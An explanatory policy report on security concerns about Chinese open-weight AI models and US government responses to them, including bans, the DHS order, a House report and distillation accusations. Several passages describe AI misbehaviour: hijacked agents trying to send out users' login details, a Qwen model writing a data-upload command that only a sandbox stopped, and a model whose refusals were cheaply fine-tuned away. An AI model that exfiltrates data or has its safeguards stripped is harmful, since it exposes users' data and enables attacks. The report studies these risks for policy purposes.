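The documented problems with DeepSeek files involve versions uploaded by third parties. Protect AI flagged several fine-tuned variants on Hugging Face that could run code when loaded or had suspicious designs, but it did not report that any of them had stolen data. Martin and colleagues counted more than a thousand search results for "deepseek-r1" within days of the release. Many were legitimate experiments, but a hurried user could easily have downloaded a stranger's copy. Downloading from the developer's official page and comparing checksums protects against such copies.

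### Agents with internet access

An agent includes software that acts on what the model writes. If that software includes a code terminal and the server has an internet connection, an upload command written by the model can run and send data out. Alibaba's Qwen model produced such a command in Cohere's test, and only the sandbox stopped it.

Hijacked agents can also leak users' data. When CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on computers it controlled, hijacked agents still tried to send out users' login details. Self-hosting did not prevent this, because the software of the company hosting the model would have carried out the command.

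Agents can also leak data without any attack. An agent that searches the web to check a clause in a confidential contract may copy the clause into its query, and the search company receives it. Some chat programs automatically load any image that an answer links to, and a model could write private text into the image's address. The owner can prevent most of these leaks by turning off tools the agent does not need and allowing connections only to approved addresses, though an approved search service would still receive the queries.

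### How far Huang's claim holds for data

Huang was talking about models that companies download, and he was largely right that those models don't send data to China. The evidence of data reaching China comes from DeepSeek's own app, website and servers, which companies that run the model themselves don't use. NowSecure, which wanted companies to ban the app, suggested that they run DeepSeek's model themselves or use Microsoft's copy. Martin and colleagues advised against using R1 in products even on a company's own servers, but their main reasons were its weakness against attacks, its censorship and the code it required.

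The Qwen upload attempt is the main exception, because it targeted a Chinese company's cloud. Businesses that give their agents an unrestricted connection would have had no protection against it. Huang's answer therefore depends, at least for agents, on using the sandbox he recommended.

His answer also doesn't help people who can't tell which arrangement they are using. A company can truthfully advertise a product as "powered by DeepSeek" whether it runs the weights in Virginia or forwards every prompt to DeepSeek's API. Its customers would have to ask whose servers process their text.

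## What US agencies and Congress did, and on what grounds

American governments first acted against a Chinese model because DeepSeek stored users' text in China. Agencies and states began banning it from official devices within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. By late 2026, the main binding restrictions still applied only to government systems and mostly to DeepSeek. The measures aimed at Moonshot and other developers were accusations, advice or proposals.

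| Date | Action | What it restricts | Legal force | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2025 | Bans by federal agencies and states | DeepSeek's app and website on official devices | Binding on public employees | Data |
| December 2025 | Defence authorisation act | DeepSeek's AI on Defense Department systems | Statute | Chinese developer |
| April 2026 | White House memorandum | Nothing | Statement of policy | Theft |
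| July 2026, published in October | Homeland Security order | DeepSeek's products, and others built with them, in civilian agencies | Binding on agencies | Data |
| September 2026 | Advisory from three security agencies | Nothing | Advice | Theft |
| November 2026 | Joint House committee report | Nothing | Recommendations | Dependence, theft and security |

### Bans and bills from 2025

In January 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and NASA blocked it. Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Like earlier bans on TikTok, these kept public employees from using the service on official equipment but did not apply to private companies.

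Such a ban addresses the worry about data because it keeps state employees from, for example, pasting a resident's medical record into DeepSeek's app at work. That worry doesn't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own server, since it sends no data to DeepSeek.

In February 2025 Representatives Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would apply across the federal government. The bill was still pending in October, when LaHood said he hoped CAISI's tests of DeepSeek would win it more bipartisan support, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI had tested the models' behavior on its own computers, so its results also applied to downloaded copies, which a ban on the app would not cover.

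Congress went further for the military. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Defense Department to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer. Because the order depends on who developed the AI, it also covers the model weights, wherever they run.

A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep all AI models from countries designated as foreign adversaries off federal computer systems. Its House sponsor is John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China. On 19 October 2026 he was still describing what it would do "if passed" (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the term ends in early January 2027, it lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

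### The April memorandum and the House investigation

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models through proxy accounts. The office argued that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" if developers had derived them from malicious exploitation. The office advises the president and does not regulate companies, so the memorandum did not ban the use of the models.

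Six days later Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. The committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) gave distillation as a central reason. The chairmen feared that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models without the safeguards, then releasing the resulting models to anyone, including criminals and hostile states.

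They were also worried about dependence on the Chinese models, citing estimates that the models' share of AI use worldwide had risen from about 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025.

Moolenaar also made a charge much closer to the argument over backdoors, saying that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data and businesses at risk", in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The announcement gave no example. In their letter to Airbnb, the chairmen quoted warnings made at a March hearing that technology from adversaries could bring surveillance and "persistent access to critical infrastructure systems". That hearing covered robots and autonomous sensors as well as AI, and a connected robot can give its maker continuing access through software updates in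 a way that a file of weights cannot.

Moolenaar also said that Chinese AI companies could hand the Chinese government "data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere". When the committees later inquired, Airbnb told them that it ran customised Qwen models on a service provider's computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Under that arrangement, Alibaba does not receive guests' messages, so it cannot give them to the Chinese government.

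The chairmen had softened their tone by the end of July. In April they had accused American firms of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash three months later, they accepted that the models could offer good performance, lower costs and an alternative to a few closed suppliers. They now wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). This aim is narrower than stopping all American companies from using Chinese weights, and it is compatible with Huang's view that many uses are safe.

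### The order to remove DeepSeek

While Bessent and Huang were arguing in public, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was preparing a binding order that requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Few people knew about the order at the time. DHS dated it 24 July, three days after Bessent's threat, but did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October.

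Chen (2026) noted in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* that the decision came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model. The July date means the release cannot have prompted the order.

DHS based the DeepSeek order on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, a council of federal agencies examines suppliers and can recommend that the government exclude a company or remove its products. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes that decision for civilian agencies, and the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence have similar powers over military and intelligence systems. The order therefore does not cover national security systems or the most highly classified networks. Agencies can ask for exceptions.

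DHS cited a risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). That risk is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's app and API. But the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording seems broad enough to include Microsoft's and Perplexity's retrained versions of R1, even when they run on an American server that sends nothing to China.

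The order's broad wording may still make sense for a government buyer. An official who buys a product built on DeepSeek cannot easily tell whether it runs the weights locally or sends text to DeepSeek's API, and the supplier could later switch between the two. Excluding both is easier to enforce, so the order does not show that DHS found anything harmful in the weights.

Moolenaar welcomed the order and called DeepSeek a tool that the Communist Party used to spy, steal and get around export controls on chips. None of those accusations depends on the model having a hidden trigger. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not cover Kimi, Qwen or GLM. It also does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as reported in The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

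### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A. They assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

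Before the July dispute, officials had considered an advisory that would in practice have discouraged companies from using Chinese models. The September advisory was about how Chinese developers had obtained their models' abilities. It gave American laboratories a reason to watch for suspicious accounts, but companies that had already downloaded Qwen learned little from it about whether Qwen was safe to run.

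The finding about the Chinese government's awareness gives some support to the argument from motive, since developers that disguised their access to American services with the state's knowledge might also be willing to hide something in their models. But their willingness to copy a stronger competitor is weak evidence that they did so, because copying has an obvious commercial reward, while secretly sabotaging their own product would put sales at risk.

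### The House report's evidence on security

Garbarino and Moolenaar published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. Its fifth finding is that the risks grow with the models' abilities and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave and how secure they are. The finding's heading does not use the word "backdoor".

Bot Mutiny, which based its summary on roughly the first 20 pages, described two main kinds of evidence for this finding. First, independent researchers had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Second, NIST and an American developer had assessed that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The committees said an estimated $4,400 was enough to reduce that model's refusal rate from roughly 95 per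 cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

The research on insecure code fits this finding well, since an ordinary coding test that never mentions Tibet or a US agency would miss the effect. It is much weaker evidence of a backdoor, because CrowdStrike, which first reported the effect, thought deliberate sabotage unlikely.

The evidence about Zhipu concerns how criminals could use the model to harm other people, not whether the model would act against a company using it for customer service. It both supports and weakens Huang's argument about openness, because the freedom to retrain a model lets companies remove censorship but also lets attackers remove safeguards.

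In their foreword, the chairmen pointed to South Korea, where attackers had breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Here again, the Chinese model was used to carry out an attack, and the foreword does not say that the banks were harmed by a model they had installed themselves.

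The report also has a classified annex, and the committees received classified briefings during their investigation. The annex could contain evidence of backdoors or cover other subjects, such as Zhipu's links to the Chinese military, which the committees also discuss in a public annex.

If officials had found a reliable trigger for a backdoor in a published model, they could release the trigger, and anyone with the weights could test it. That would be unusually convincing for a claim based on intelligence. They might still keep the trigger secret while users removed the model, since criminals could use it too, or to conceal how they had found it.

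### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

The chairmen compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Despite a 2012 warning from the House Intelligence Committee, American carriers, mostly small and rural, bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen feared that Chinese models would become just as hard to remove.

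In the committees' case studies, Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handled roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads measure interest better than use, because an engineer may discard a downloaded model or build it into a product that serves millions of people.

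DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A carrier replacing Huawei equipment has to buy new hardware and install it on towers, while a company replacing a model mainly has to choose another, adjust its software and test the results. DoorDash had reason to make the job sound easy, and a hospital or power company might need longer, but it would be unusual for the switch to take years and cost billions of dollars.

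The industry's open letter made nearly the opposite argument about dependence, that open weights help customers avoid becoming "locked into a single provider" because they can control their own data and run a model where they like (Nvidia). This is true of a version a company has already downloaded, which it can keep using even if the developer closes down or changes its prices.

The chairmen's worry applies more to future versions. They noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that relied on free upgrades could face higher costs or have to switch models, even if no Chinese model contained a backdoor.

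The committees found that cost and performance were driving the adoption of Chinese models, and that American developers offered few comparable open models. In the most recent independent ranking they examined, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. A company that refuses Chinese models may therefore have to accept a weaker open model or send its data to a closed American service, losing much of the control that made self-hosting attractive.

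### The report's recommendations

The committees made 12 recommendations, none binding unless Congress or the administration acts on it. The strictest would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A hotel company with no federal contracts could keep using Qwen for customer support, but a contractor writing software for the Navy could not use it for that work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists an American open-weight initiative and systematic evaluation of Chinese models among the recommendations.

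Garbarino and Moolenaar asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Another bill, which was advancing in Congress in early September, would also promote American open models and would publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

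Two further recommendations would help people find out which models they are using. A provenance standard would set rules for recording where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials would list a product's models and other components. Neither would detect a hidden trigger, but if someone later found one in Kimi, companies with accurate records could quickly identify the products they needed to replace.

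### The difficulty of tracing derived models

Such records depend on companies knowing and disclosing where their models come from. The public learned that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Cursor's customers might have used Composer 2 for work under contracts that forbade Chinese AI.

An investigator who has the weights of two models can often tell whether one is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and leaves the design intact, so a copy's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model. Outsiders cannot make this comparison if a company keeps the derived model on its own servers. They must instead look for clues in the model's answers or in the technical details of the service, and extensive retraining can remove some of these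 clues.

Distillation makes the question harder, because a model that an American developer trains from scratch on Qwen's answers may reproduce some of Qwen's behavior without sharing any of its weights. DeepSeek also trained versions of Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, so those models combine an American company's original weights with a Chinese company's later training.

If a law banned everything that a Chinese model had influenced, companies could rarely prove that they complied. They could more easily follow a law that covered only official releases from Chinese developers, but a reseller could avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. The scope of the DHS order's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is somewhere between these, and agencies and suppliers will have to decide what it includes.

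### What became of the sanctions threat

By late November the government seemed to be moving towards disclosure. Reuters reported on 18 November that the administration was considering requiring American companies to say publicly that they used Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. In July, when Bessent threatened sanctions, he had also mentioned telling customers about such use.

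The timing helps explain the milder approach. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November and struck a warm tone. In its report the next day, Reuters mentioned no sanctions or Entity List additions resulting from Bessent's threat. If the government had just punished Moonshot, it would also have had little reason to choose a disclosure rule to avoid offending Beijing. American companies apparently remained free to download and run Kimi K3.

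Adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts exports to a company, would not by itself have stopped Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet it kept publishing models that Americans could download, and Hugging Face used one of them to investigate the July attack on its systems. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to obtain American chips and technology, which is a relevant response to an accusation of theft, but it would not protect users from any hidden behaviour in the models.

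Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with Moonshot. Paying for its API would then normally be illegal. A company running K3 weights it had already downloaded would pay Moonshot nothing and might need no further contact with it. Large users whose licences required a separate agreement would no longer be able to negotiate one. The threat of sanctions therefore mainly affected hosted services and commercial contracts, although the argument with Huang was about downloaded models.

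### Free-speech limits on a ban

The government has much more freedom to choose its own software than to tell private citizens what they may download. The most far-reaching proposal on private use was Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill, which would have banned importing AI technology developed in China but did not become law. Critics pointed out that under the bill, someone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could have faced prison.

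Sanctions would probably rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from that power, and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights are informational material, and the government could answer that they are a working product, more like a machine than a book.

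A similar question is whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People do not read weights the way programmers read code, but researchers do publish and study them, and the resulting model can write essays and answer political questions. A court could therefore accept or reject the comparison.

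A ban on Chinese model weights would need a different justification from the one the Supreme Court accepted in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). In that case, the Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American business, accepting the government's interest in keeping the data of some 170 million American users from China. A self-hosted model does not send that kind of data to its developer.

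Propaganda would be a weaker legal ground for a ban than a backdoor. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban based on Qwen's answers about Taiwan would face a similar objection. With evidence of a working backdoor, the government would be regulating a danger to computers rather than a political opinion.

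### Security standards and labels as alternatives

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. On this view, American rules that penalised open weights would favour closed systems at home and let other countries lead in open ones. The argument is stronger against rules for all open models than against a restriction on Chinese models alone, which could help American open developers by removing their cheapest competitors.

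Fedasiuk, who generally favours tighter controls on Chinese AI, preferred labels to a ban. He told Rest of World that developers could remove the censorship with further training after a model's release, and that companies could label products built on Chinese models, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales thought countries could also classify models for appropriate uses, much as they rate films.

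A label of origin would help more with political censorship than with insecure code, because knowing where code came from does not reveal a missing login check. To catch flaws like that, buyers need testing rules that apply to the finished software, whichever country's model wrote it.

CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that published Remler's report, recommended that the Commerce Department set best practices for testing models that cloud companies host for others. A few large cloud companies are easier to supervise than the thousands of customers who rent models from them. CNAS also wanted CISA to issue alerts about advanced Chinese systems, and Commerce to publish a national security risk assessment of each system within 72 hours of its release.

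A 72-hour assessment may be enough to measure some of a model's abilities and could warn companies about obvious weaknesses, but it would be dangerous to treat it as assurance that the model has no hidden triggers. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to complete an assessment that included hijacking and jailbreak tests, and it published no backdoor search with that assessment.

### The Chinese response

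Chinese officials have responded mostly to the accusation of theft. In July, the Commerce Ministry rejected Kratsios's charge against Moonshot. Reuters later reported that, after this rejection, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with their American counterparts that month. A few days before Bessent's threat, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

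Some observers took this as a promise that China would keep releasing its best models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought they read too much into one line. Xi went on to cite the need to strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure security and controllability". China's rules on generative AI likewise give equal weight to development and security, and Webster judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

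Beijing has its own reasons to hesitate over open releases, since anyone can use a published model for cyberattacks, including attacks on China. If it did restrict them, American companies would lose access to new Chinese weights without any action by Washington. They could keep running the copies they already had, but could no longer expect the developer to publish a version that corrected any flaws.
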